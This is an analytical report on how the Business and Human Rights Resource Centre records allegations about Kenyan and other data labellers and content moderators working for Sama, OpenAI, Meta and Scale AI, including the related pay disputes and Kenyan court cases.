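# The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre on data labellers and content moderators in AI supply chains

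## What is the Centre, and how does it handle an allegation against a company?

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre is an English charity that collects public allegations of human rights abuse by companies, invites the companies to answer, and publishes the allegation and the answer together. Its files cover mines, garment factories, wind farms and, increasingly, the technology industry. They include a record on data workers, the people who label data (tag text, images or video to train or test AI systems) or moderate content (review what users post and remove what breaks a platform's rules). Much of that record concerns Kenya, where the outsourcing firm Sama employed people on contracts for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook. Journalists, campaign groups and the workers themselves did most of the original reporting, so the reliability of the Centre's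 record depends a good deal on how it gathers those reports, puts them to the companies and files the results.

According to the Carnegie Council's profile *Christopher L. Avery*, Avery was a human rights lawyer who had spent twelve years at Amnesty International when he started the project as a website in late 2000. It became the Centre in September 2002. The Business and Human Rights Centre (2025) said in a press notice of 2 December that it had dropped "Resource" from its name to make the name simpler and closer to what it does.

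The Centre has a team of more than 80 people around the world. Its income in the year to March 2025 was £4.96 million, mostly from foundations, with about 20% from government bodies (*Annual Impact Report 2024/25*). Its policy is to take no donations directly from companies, though senior managers consider gifts from corporate foundations and senior executives case by case (*Partners and endorsements*). In August 2025 it set up a trading subsidiary, BHRRC Solutions Ltd, to supply its data to companies (*Trustees Annual Report and Statutory Accounts*, 2025). The donations policy does not cover sales, so the Centre could in time earn money from firms whose conduct it records.

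### From the AI developer to the data worker

AI developers and social media platforms need large amounts of human judgement, and often buy it from outsourcing firms. The client pays the firm, which recruits, pays and supervises the workers, so a worker may spend months on one company's product without having a contract with that company. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, described Sama as the "middle-man" in such a chain: a San Francisco company with a large Nairobi office that provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa.

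According to the Centre's company profile, *Sama*, the company began in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource and became a for-profit company in 2019, with the old non-profit as a shareholder. It was founded on "impact sourcing", which meant hiring young people from poor neighbourhoods to do digital work for foreign clients, paying them formal wages, and expecting them to move on to better jobs. There is some evidence that the jobs raised earnings. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, describes a randomised experiment by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years. The result concerns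 earnings and employment, so it doesn't show what moderators had to look at or how Sama treated people who complained.

Vota argues that Sama depended too heavily on a single client. Meta first contracted the firm in 2017, for data labelling. Sama dropped its work for OpenAI in early 2022 and left content moderation in January 2023, cutting about 200 jobs, but kept other work for Meta. Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) that Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 Nairobi employees on 16 April 2026 because Meta had ended a major contract. Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the firm was liquidating its assets by November.

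The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what a client owes the workers in such a chain. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, but they have no legal force by themselves. Under the Principles, every company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process for finding, preventing and accounting for harm, in its own operations and its business relationships. A company that caused or contributed to a supplier's abuse should help put the harm right. If its products are only linked to the abuse through the supplier, the company should use what influence it has to prevent or reduce the abuse, but need not provide the remedy itself.

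### One allegation, step by step

A 2014 labour dispute shows the Centre's process at its best. NXP Semiconductors, a Dutch company that made components for Apple's iPhone, dismissed all 24 elected union representatives at a factory in the Philippines. In mid-July IndustriALL, a global federation of unions, published a statement calling the dismissals illegal. The Centre's work starts with a public report of this kind, from a union, a campaign group or a newspaper.

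Staff first check whether the company has already answered the allegation. The Centre's *Company Response Mechanism* explains that they request a response only if they find no existing answer and the report makes a serious allegation against a particular company. A researcher then puts the allegation to the company and follows up with further messages and phone calls to officials at different levels, according to Menno Kamminga's *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* (2015), the first systematic study of the results.

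NXP replied, confirming the dismissals. It argued that the union's strike had itself been illegal and called its decision painful but necessary. On 13 August the Centre linked to the union's statement and NXP's reply in its Weekly Update, an email newsletter. IndustriALL then wrote a rejoinder. The Centre invited NXP to answer that too, and sent out the second round on 3 September. If NXP had not replied, the Centre would have published the union's statement with a note saying so.

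By the end of September the two sides had reached a settlement that included rehiring half of the dismissed representatives and raising wages. In *The Alchemy of Business and Human Rights (Part IV)*, an essay on HuffPost's platform for outside contributors, Aaron Marr Page (2016) thought the exchange had pushed both sides to consider each other's views more carefully. It may have, but IndustriALL was also running its own campaign at the time and had tied the dispute to the publicity around the iPhone 6, so nobody can say how much the Centre contributed to the settlement.

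The Centre also publishes some material that does not begin with a question to a company, such as lawsuit profiles. Each profile summarises the facts alleged, the parties, their legal arguments and the proceedings so far. According to the Centre's *Lawsuit Profiles*, staff choose cases for the salience of the abuse, the litigation strategy and the chance of a precedent. The collection therefore does not show how often workers sue or win. The Centre's *Lawsuit Profiles Database* held 343 profiles in September 2026, including one of a Kenyan case against Meta and Sama.

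The Centre's *Technology company dashboards* (2025) cover 121 firms. Each dashboard brings together a firm's financial details, lawsuits, scores from outside benchmarks, indicators such as whether it has a human rights policy, and all the allegations the Centre has collected about it.

The Centre's thematic trackers are organised by type of harm. The one on migrant workers goes back to January 2022, and *Methodology* sets out its rules. Each entry is one discrete case of alleged abuse, which can be linked to the employer, the recruiter and the buyer of the goods or services. The Business and Human Rights Centre (2026) recorded 747 cases for 2025. A single allegation in a public source is enough for a company to appear in the Centre's *Allegations of abuse against migrant workers*. The Centre does not independently verify the allegations. It also does not send a response request if the company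 has already had the opportunity to respond or faces a lawsuit, so a missing response does not always mean that the company refused to give one. Sama's profile carries a flag saying that the firm features on at least one tracker, without naming which. The flag is a pointer to further material, not a finding.

### What the response rates can and cannot show

The Centre's best-known statistic is the share of its requests that companies answer, and the published figures differ widely. Kamminga counted 1,877 requests and 1,317 answers between 2005 and January 2014. The Centre's ten-year review of the technology sector, *Accusations and actions*, covered over 700 requests to over 300 companies. The general response rate on the Centre's website changed sharply between an earlier version of the *Company Response Mechanism* page and the current one.

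| Count | Period | Requests | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamminga | 2005 to January 2014 | 1,877, all sectors | 70% |
| The Centre's technology review | 2013 to 2023 | Over 700, technology only | 48% |
| The Centre's website, September 2025 | "All time" | Not stated | 59% |
| The Centre's website, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 43% |

These numbers do not form a series, and the two website figures are unlikely to measure the same thing. If both were up to date and pooled every request since 2005, the rate could have fallen from 59% to 43% in ten months only if the total number of requests had grown by about 37% and companies had ignored every new one. More likely, the older figure was out of date or the Centre changed its method. The current page gives an "average", which might be an average of each company's own rate, so that a firm with one request counts as much as a firm with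 forty. On that page, the Centre does not explain why the figure changed.

The difference between Kamminga's figure for information technology, 68%, and the 48% in the later review is also weak evidence that the industry has become less responsive, because Kamminga sorted companies into sectors under a different scheme from the Centre's. The trend within the technology review is better evidence because it comes from one dataset. Companies answered 57% of requests in 2018 and 40% in 2023. But the Centre was widening its outreach, and companies it approached for the first time may have been less inclined to reply than those it had dealt with for years. The Centre considers the fall a concern even allowing for this. The review does not give a response rate for a fixed group of companies asked throughout the period, which would test whether the wider outreach explains the fall.

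Meta received 43 requests over the decade, the most of any technology company, ahead of Amazon with 24 and Google with 19. That count measures how often campaigners and journalists published something about Meta that the Centre then took up. Kamminga points out that large and visible companies attract more reports, and that some companies are easier to research.

A company's silence is similarly hard to interpret. In those ten years, Apple answered none of the 13 requests it received and Telegram none of its 11. Kamminga argues that because the Centre's staff are so persistent, a failure to reply must be deliberate, and that it breaches the duty under the Guiding Principles to consult the people a company may affect. The first claim is plausible, though Kamminga is a former trustee of the Centre and used its database as he found it. The second goes further than the Principles, which call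 for consultation with affected groups and other relevant stakeholders. A company could in theory talk at length to its suppliers' workers while ignoring letters from a charity. Kamminga treats silence as a reason for closer scrutiny, not as evidence of abuse, and the Centre also warns readers that a response rate does not reflect a company's actual conduct.

In the technology review, companies with a human rights policy answered 62% of requests, while those with no policy, code of conduct or transparency report answered 36%. Kamminga had found a similar pattern. Members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate initiative, answered 88% of requests, and his totals imply a rate of about 66% for other companies. The Centre concludes that companies should adopt human rights policies. But a firm large enough to publish one probably also employs someone to answer letters about human rights,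 and it may have a consumer brand to protect. The review does not separate these explanations, so the correlation does not show whether adopting a policy would lead a company to answer more letters, let alone treat its suppliers' workers better.

### The 2016 critique

Page's essay praised the Centre as the essential civil society institution in its field, but mainly attacked the rules of this exchange. The Centre published every answer without holding it to any standard. ExxonMobil, facing allegations that ranged from climate science to military torture in Indonesia, replied that the report in question contained "multiple inaccuracies" but identified none of them. The full reply from India's National Hydroelectric Power Corporation to a list of community demands was "Everything is resolved. Work resumed."

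The parties were also unequal. Page's main example was a land dispute in Colombia. A local group had announced a protest over threats and attempted evictions, which it blamed on the national police and the oil company Occidental Petroleum. In its reply, Occidental called the farming families "illegal squatters", although they had won a court ruling for compensation and resettlement in 2011. The Centre circulated the reply to some 16,000 newsletter subscribers. The original announcement existed only in Spanish, so people reading the Centre's profile in English found only the company's version. IndustriALL had the staff to write a rejoinder within weeks, but Page suspected that the families may not have known the exchange was taking place.

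Page proposed that the Centre tell the original complainants when a company was preparing a reply, so that it could publish their rebuttal alongside, and that it find volunteers to help those who could not write one. He also wanted the Centre to publish only company replies that identified each key allegation, answered it, and described any due diligence on the issue. He conceded that this standard might drive companies away. This is the main difficulty with his proposal, since the Centre could get better replies but fewer of them. He gave no source for his estimate that more than 86% of invited companies replied, which is far above the 70% in Kamminga's study the year before.

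The Centre reposted the essay on its site in May 2016 and replied with a public call for advice, *Help us enhance our Company Response Mechanism*. It defended part of its practice, saying that its researchers try to stay in touch with the community or campaign group behind an allegation and invite them to respond to what the company has written. This only partly answers Page's objection, because the rejoinder comes after the company's version has already gone out. The Centre conceded the point about the quality of answers. It wrote that it recorded even public relations statements and aggressive counter-attacks as company responses, and that it was struggling to find a way forward.

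The Centre had already graded companies' answers in a 2015 briefing on British companies, which Kamminga describes. The scale ran from 0, for a reply that failed to address the concerns, to 4, for genuine dialogue with victims or civil society. The description of the process on the Centre's website in 2026 includes no such scale or minimum standard, only a caution that the quality of responses varies. A response rate therefore counts the hydroelectric company's five-word reply the same as NXP's detailed one.

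## What has the Centre recorded about data workers, and how did the companies answer?

The Centre's main entries on data workers include answers that TIME magazine, the human rights organisation Equidem and two newspaper reporters obtained by putting the allegations to the companies. The Centre published these answers as extracts or summaries, so how much a reader learns of each company's side depends on what the investigators asked and how much of the reply the Centre kept.

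### OpenAI and Sama, 2023

In late 2021 OpenAI was building a tool to detect descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, so that ChatGPT would not show users such material. The tool had to learn from examples labelled by people. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and sent it tens of thousands of text passages, some graphically describing child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Around three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled the passages.

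TIME published its investigation of this work, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), on 18 January 2023. The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and on anonymous interviews with four Sama employees who worked on the project. Five days later the Centre posted extracts as *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023), stating as fact in the headline that the workers were underpaid. It added no research of its own and credited the German newspaper Die Zeit as the author, apparently by mistake.

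All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of a sexual act performed in front of a child. They were entitled to counselling, but said the sessions were unhelpful and that pressure to be productive made them rare. Sama replied that its staff could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. The Centre's extracts include the workers' complaint about counselling but not this denial.

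Sama and the workers also disagreed about the workload. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 to well over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70. Over nine hours, that would allow nearly eight minutes per passage, compared with two to four by the employees' figures. Perrigo attributed the higher figures to the employees rather than to a document, so it is their word against Sama's.

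According to Perrigo, the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The most junior labellers, called agents, made up most of the teams. They earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus roughly $70 because the material was explicit. Sama said the range was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top. Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

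| Pay figure | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 rate |
|---|---|---|
| TIME: agent, minimum | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| TIME: agent who exceeded every target | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| TIME: quality analyst who met every target | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Sama: bottom of its range | $1.46 | 11.7% |
| Sama: top of its range, job not stated | $3.74 | 29.9% |

The rest of the $12.50 was not all profit. Sama said the rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labellers, their quality analysts and their team leaders. Taxes on the workers' pay also came out of the rate, and so did the supervisors' wages if OpenAI paid only for the hours of labelling. Sama's margin would depend on its overheads and the number of supervisors per labeller, and Perrigo's article gives neither.

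The two accounts differ by only 14 cents an hour for the lowest-paid workers. Both figures are below the $1.52 an hour that Perrigo gives as the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, though Kenya has no universal minimum wage and legal minimums are usually stated before tax. The accounts differ more at the top of the range, which matters less because most of the workers were agents. The Centre's page gives both pay ranges, but readers couldn't do this calculation from that page alone because the extracts leave out the $12.50 rate and Sama's explanation of it.

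OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan work had contributed to the detection tool. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them refuse work without penalty. This was what OpenAI had believed about its supplier, so it does not contradict the workers' accounts. In its statement to TIME, OpenAI did not explain how, or whether, it had checked.

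Some of the former labellers later petitioned Kenya's parliament, and OpenAI responded again, this time to the trade publication ITWeb Africa. According to its article *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, the company acknowledged that this was "challenging work" and said it set its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims, including that they had received no psychosocial support during the contract. That claim goes further than what the four employees had told TIME. Sama's attendance records for counselling sessions, if it kept any, would show which account is more accurate.

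The Centre's extracts also simplify the end of the contract, attributing it to the traumatic nature of the work. According to Perrigo's full article, Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI in February 2022, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the pilot began, and that Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. OpenAI called this a miscommunication, saying it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files.

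All four employees said managers had instead blamed an earlier TIME article, published on 14 February, about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company was winding down the OpenAI work. Since the image pilot took place in the same month, both explanations may be partly right. Because of the cancellation, some workers lost their jobs, and most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had been nearly 30% of an agent's pay before commission.

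### Equidem's interviews, 2025

TIME had interviewed four people on one project. Equidem looked for similar problems across several countries and clients, and published its findings on 28 May 2025. In *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*, the Centre wrote that the study covered 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. According to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary by the online research library Altiorem, Equidem was in contact with 116 workers and interviewed 113 of them between August and October 2024. Of these, 42 worked for firms serving Meta, 24 for firms serving ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 17 for firms serving OpenAI. Equidem's own page for the study, *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), lists Ghana as a fourth country.

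Workers described days of up to 20 hours, pay cuts for missed targets and penalties for taking leave, even when ill. Some had no written contract. Others said their employers had retaliated against them for organising, and non-disclosure agreements kept many from talking about their conditions. They reported insomnia, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, and one person had lost 15 kilos in six to eight months.

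The pay system may help explain why people kept working at such a pace. Altiorem reports that bonuses could make up as much as 70% of a moderator's total pay, and that employers withheld them to discipline workers. One worker in Ghana got 72% of his pay from bonuses, and his base salary did not cover his needs. Some supervisors threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of wellbeing breaks in a week. Workers in that position have a reason to keep going after a distressing video, even if their employer officially offers support. Equidem recommended capping performance bonuses at 25% of total pay.

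Moderators in Colombia and Kenya reported having 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases in a shift. At that pace, even 1,000 cases would take less than three and a half hours, so the figures probably come from different jobs or leave out part of the work. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites another Equidem figure, 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. One person could report several incidents, so fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed. The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist at some suppliers, but they can't show how common the practices are, especially at OpenAI's suppliers, where the sample was 17 people.

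Equidem sent its findings to four companies before publication, and three replied between 24 April and 15 May. ByteDance did not respond. Meta said it takes support for content reviewers seriously and requires its contractors to provide trained practitioners on site around the clock. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, pointed to an anonymous hotline and to improvements it said it was making. OpenAI replied twice and, by the Centre's account, said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims.

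Of the three answers, only OpenAI's is an outright denial, and it is hard to assess. The Centre does not say how OpenAI investigated, or whether the company spoke to any workers. Equidem had given its interviewees pseudonyms to protect them from retaliation, which would have made individual accounts difficult to trace. The Centre's tracker record of *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) lists OpenAI and Meta as clients in Kenya but gives the employer as "Not Reported". Sama had stopped working for OpenAI more than two years before the interviews, so the 17 workers may have been recalling old jobs or working for another supplier. Outsiders cannot check the allegation or the denial without the supplier's name.

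Meta's answer about what its contracts require is relevant, but workers were complaining about what happened in practice, and a requirement only helps if someone enforces it. Meta had given much the same reply a month before Equidem's report came out, when it told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its contracts contained expectations about counselling and training. The Bureau's article, *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* (Wilmot and Hall, 2025), reported on about 150 Meta moderators in Ghana who worked for the French outsourcing firm Teleperformance. The moderators described a suicide attempt and at least one dismissal for demanding better conditions. The Centre published extracts from that article too.

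### Remotasks in the Philippines

Remotasks paid people by the task and treated them as freelancers, so its workers had the more basic worry of whether they would be paid. On 30 August 2023 the Centre posted extracts from *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (Tan and Cabato, 2023), an article in The Independent. The reporters had interviewed 36 current and former workers in the Philippines and examined payment records, financial statements and internal company messages. All but two of the workers said that Remotasks had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished.

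Many also said they often earned far less than the local minimum wage, which ranged from $6 to $10 a day by region. At first they could make as much as $200 a week, but rates collapsed in 2021, around the time the platform expanded to India and Venezuela. A former staff member told the reporters that pay per task on some projects had fallen from $10 to less than one cent. Remotasks's terms and conditions allowed it to withhold payment for work it considered inaccurate, and workers who tried to recover missing pay said they sometimes lost their accounts.

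Scale AI told the reporters that its pay system was "continually improving" and that payment delays or interruptions were "exceedingly rare". The internal messages are evidence against the second claim, because supervisors often posted notices about late or missing payments, on some projects several times in a month. The company could still argue that the 36 workers weren't typical, since former employees put the number of Filipino workers on the platform at 10,000 or more. Scale AI is best placed to settle the matter by counting late and rejected payments across all of them. In the Centre's extracts from its statement, the company doesn't address the level of pay.

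Scale AI later told the news agency AFP, whose report CTV News carried, that it paid at least the minimum hourly wage in every country where it operated. For piecework, that claim depends on how long the company assumes a task will take. Kenyan labellers also told AFP that Remotasks had cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Scale AI replied that it had closed accounts for rule violations and had paid for all completed tasks. Both statements could be true if the company does not count rejected work as completed.

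The platform's ownership changed in June 2025, when Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with the company. It told Fortune, in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), that it had already been winding down the relationship and wanted more specialised data, but it did not mention working conditions.

### Did the Centre ask the companies itself?

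The Centre does not appear to have published any request to Sama, Meta, OpenAI or Scale AI about data work. This is probably because it has a rule against questioning a company that has already had a chance to respond, and reporters or campaigners had approached the companies in each case. The Centre may also have sent requests that it did not publish.

The Centre did contact some of these companies about other matters. On 11 March 2023, less than seven weeks after it posted the TIME extracts, it wrote to OpenAI about ChatGPT's effect on democracy, and OpenAI did not reply (*OpenAI did not respond to concerns about ChatGPT's potential impact*). OpenAI also did not answer a request in April 2025 about the war in Gaza. Meta (2025) did reply to the Centre that September, about posts in a Facebook group that violated its rules on human exploitation. The response rates for these companies therefore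 probably reveal little about how they treat questions on data work.

In April 2025 the Centre questioned four other firms, Accenture, Appen, Teleperformance and Telus, about the treatment of content moderators in Europe, where researchers had held focus groups with workers. *Outsourced & migrant content moderators report severe, detrimental mental health impacts* sets out the Centre's questions: what mental health support and breaks each firm provided, whether it monitored staff physically or digitally, and how it protected migrant workers, whose visas can depend on the job. All except Telus answered. The four firms supply moderation or related services to other companies, so even here the Centre did not put its questions to the platforms that buy the work.

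When the Centre relies on questions asked by others, its record has gaps if the companies don't reply. In April 2025 it posted extracts from Rest of World's *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* (2025), a report on the secrecy of outsourcing firms. Neither Sama nor Meta had answered the reporters by their deadline. Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, had got more information by demanding her own records under European data protection law. Sama sent her some payslips and part of her non-disclosure agreement, but did not tell her that it had shared her data with Meta. She learned this when she made the same request to Facebook.

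The entry on Sama's redundancies of April 2026 has a similar gap, as it includes no explanation from Meta. It consists of extracts from Nzomo (2026), *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*, including Sama's statement that client programmes change. Pixel Envy's *Dispute Over Fate of Kenyan Workers* quotes the explanation Meta gave BBC News, which was that Sama had not met Meta's standards. Sama disputes this. Two months earlier, Sama workers had told Swedish newspapers that they had seen intimate recordings from Meta's smart glasses, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta ended the contract because the workers spoke out.

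## Which lawsuits and unions has the Centre followed, and where do they stand?

The Centre has pages on two Kenyan lawsuits against Meta and Sama. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, brought the first in 2022. About 185 other moderators brought the second in 2023, after Sama announced that it was closing its moderation operation. Judges have repeatedly refused to dismiss the cases, but as of the last reported ruling, in April 2026, none had decided whether the companies broke the law.

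### Motaung's case

Sama recruited Motaung from South Africa in 2019. According to the Centre's lawsuit profile, *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, his lawyers allege that Sama advertised moderation jobs under titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants that they would see disturbing material. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. The Centre states as background fact that moderating graphic content caused these conditions, but that would have to be tested at trial.

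Motaung tried to form a union, and Sama fired him soon afterwards. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. It also accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk". Sama presents this as misconduct, but the accusation could also help Motaung, because it suggests that the firm was worried about how Meta would react to the organising.

He filed his case in Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court on 10 May 2022. He bases the forced labour claim on the job advertisements, which he says tricked people into work they had not agreed to do. His trafficking claim is that Sama brought disadvantaged workers, some from other African countries, to the job on false pretences. He also alleges union-busting, irregular pay, poor mental health support and privacy violations.

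Motaung is seeking compensation for current and former Sama employees, and asking that outsourced moderators get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff. He also wants the court to protect union rights and order an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing". In court it argued that Motaung could not sue on behalf of people he had not named, and that as a foreigner living outside Kenya he had no standing to sue at all.

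Meta says it was never his employer. His lawyers reply that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because moderators worked inside Facebook's own systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement. If a court accepts this, Meta could be liable for what Sama did on its behalf.

### The mass dismissal

On 10 January 2023 Sama told its moderators at a town hall meeting that Meta had refused to renew the contract and that their jobs would be cut. In its written notice, Sama instead said that it had chosen to concentrate on labelling images and would not renew. About 260 people stood to lose their jobs. In March, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, a Luxembourg-based outsourcing firm that was taking over the work. More joined in April, and later reports put the total between 183 and 187.

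The moderators argue that the redundancies were not genuine, since Facebook still needed people to do the same work, and that the companies were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. They also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. According to the Centre's page on the case, *Kenya: Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*, none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview. That fits the allegation of a blacklist but does not show whether Meta ordered one.

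On the same page, the Centre states as fact that Sama dismissed the moderators "without just cause or compensation". The central question in the lawsuit is whether there was just cause. The claim about compensation conflicts with the moderators' own evidence, which the court summarised in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). In February 2023 Sama offered 15 days' salary for each year of service, an extra month's pay, a flight home and a year of counselling, but the moderators said it would pay only if they signed a promise not to disparage the company. The Centre also reports, from the moderators' filing, that Sama never issued a redundancy notice. Notices of 10 and 18 January do appear in the court papers, but the moderators called them termination letters in disguise.

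They also described their work in sworn statements. Mahlet Yilma Lemma applied from Ethiopia in 2019 for what Sama had advertised as a call centre job. Her offer letter called her a content moderator, but she said she learned what that meant only during training in Nairobi. She had to review 500 to 1,000 items a day, taking no more than a minute on average for each. For videos, she watched the first and last 15 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 items in an eight-hour day would have been hard if many were videos, because she would have had less than 29 seconds for each item.

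Another moderator reviewed footage from the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. She said she screamed at her desk the first time she saw a killing on live video. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor, but she said the counsellors mostly nodded and listened, and were not qualified to treat trauma.

### What the judges have decided

The main rulings concern whether the cases can proceed and what should happen in the meantime.

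| Date | Decision | Favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Meta remains a defendant in Motaung's case | Motaung |
| 20 April 2023 | The labour court can hear the mass dismissal case against Meta | Moderators |
| 2 June 2023 | Interim orders protect the moderators' jobs | Moderators |
| 7 December 2023 | Meta is not in contempt of court | Meta |
| 20 September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals on jurisdiction | Motaung and the moderators |
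| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal lifts the June 2023 orders | Meta and Sama |
| April 2026 | Meta and Sama witnesses must face cross-examination | Motaung and the moderators |

Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because the companies being sued were American and Irish and did not trade in Kenya. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri kept Meta in the case and let Motaung seek the permission he needed to serve court papers on a company abroad. The Centre's profile describes this decision more broadly, as a ruling that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Gakeri granted the permission in January 2024, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. In the mass dismissal case, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi held in April 2023 that it did not matter whether the alleged violations occurred in a physical or a virtual space.

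The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenges to both rulings in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). It held that whether Meta did business in Kenya or had employed anyone there was disputed, and that a court could settle this only after hearing evidence at a full trial, so Meta can still contest both points.

### Was Meta the real employer?

The moderators' best result came on 2 June 2023, when Justice Byram Ongaya called Meta their "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent. His reasoning depended on a Meta system called SRT, through which Meta supplied each item for review, along with the rules and performance targets, and tracked moderators' time, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers copied the performance figures from SRT onto payslips. Ongaya concluded that Meta provided the work, controlled how people did it and paid for it through Sama. He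 ordered the companies to keep the moderators in their jobs and provide proper medical and psychiatric care while the case continued.

Foxglove (2023), the British campaign group supporting the moderators, overstated the ruling when it announced that the court had found the redundancy a sham. Ongaya was deciding only whether to grant temporary protection. To get it, the moderators had to show a prima facie case, meaning one that looks likely to succeed on the material available so far, and that they would otherwise suffer harm that damages could not put right. If he was in doubt, he could weigh the hardship to each side. He decided all three points in the moderators' favour. He found that Sama's shifting explanations did not justify the redundancy, but a trial judge could hear more evidence and disagree.

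Ongaya also relied on the companies' failure to show him the outsourcing contract or explain how it divided an employer's duties between them. In an earlier Kenyan case that he cited, the court saw such a contract and found that the outsourcing firm was the sole employer. Meta could therefore strengthen its defence by producing its contract, unless the terms confirm how much control it had.

His order against blacklisting is also weaker evidence of a blacklist than it might seem, because he made no finding that one existed. He granted the order as a restatement of existing law, and Majorel did not seem to oppose it. He had struck out Majorel's two affidavits because the person who witnessed them had no current practising certificate.

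Ongaya found at this interim stage that moderation was inherently hazardous and had made some claimants mentally ill. He cited a psychiatrist's letter diagnosing Lemma with insomnia, but the psychiatrist had linked it to her changing sleeping hours and recommended day shifts. The letter is therefore better evidence about Sama's shift patterns than about the effects of graphic content.

Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), an e-commerce news item, gives a larger figure. It mentions a 2024 lawsuit alleging severe PTSD, depression and anxiety among 140 former Sama moderators. This may refer to medical evidence in the mass dismissal case rather than to a separate suit. If so, the figure covers about three-quarters of the claimants. The court would still need to know how doctors had assessed them and what other trauma they had suffered, since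 some of the claimants were war refugees.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal lifted Ongaya's orders. Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* that the judges said he should not have issued open-ended orders, or extended the moderators' contracts before a full hearing on whether those contracts bound Meta and Sama. They declined to say more to avoid prejudicing the trial. The trial judge can still consider Ongaya's view of who employed the moderators, but his orders no longer protect their jobs.

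The Centre's two main pages on the cases report Meta's defeat on jurisdiction that month but leave out this ruling. The profile of Motaung's case still links to a June 2023 news story whose headline calls Meta the moderators' primary employer. A reader relying on the Centre could easily think the finding still has legal force.

### Failed talks and the ruling of April 2026

In August 2023 Meta and the moderators agreed to mediate their dispute. Kenya's former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, was to lead the talks, which had a 21-day limit. The talks collapsed that October, according to MyJoyOnline. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. The Centre records the agreement to mediate but not the collapse.

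The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for failing to pay wages as the interim orders required. Meta argued that it couldn't owe wages to people it had never employed. Nderi found that Meta had not breached the order "deliberately and contemptuously", according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). He did not decide whether Meta had been the employer. DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* reported that the moderators had 45 days to amend their application.

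Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision without giving a new date. The Centre posted an extract from Capital News' *Kenya: Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026), in which the petitioners said they might ask Kenya's chief justice to step in. The court later ruled, but in July, three months after the ruling, the Centre's profile of Motaung's case still listed the postponement as the latest development.

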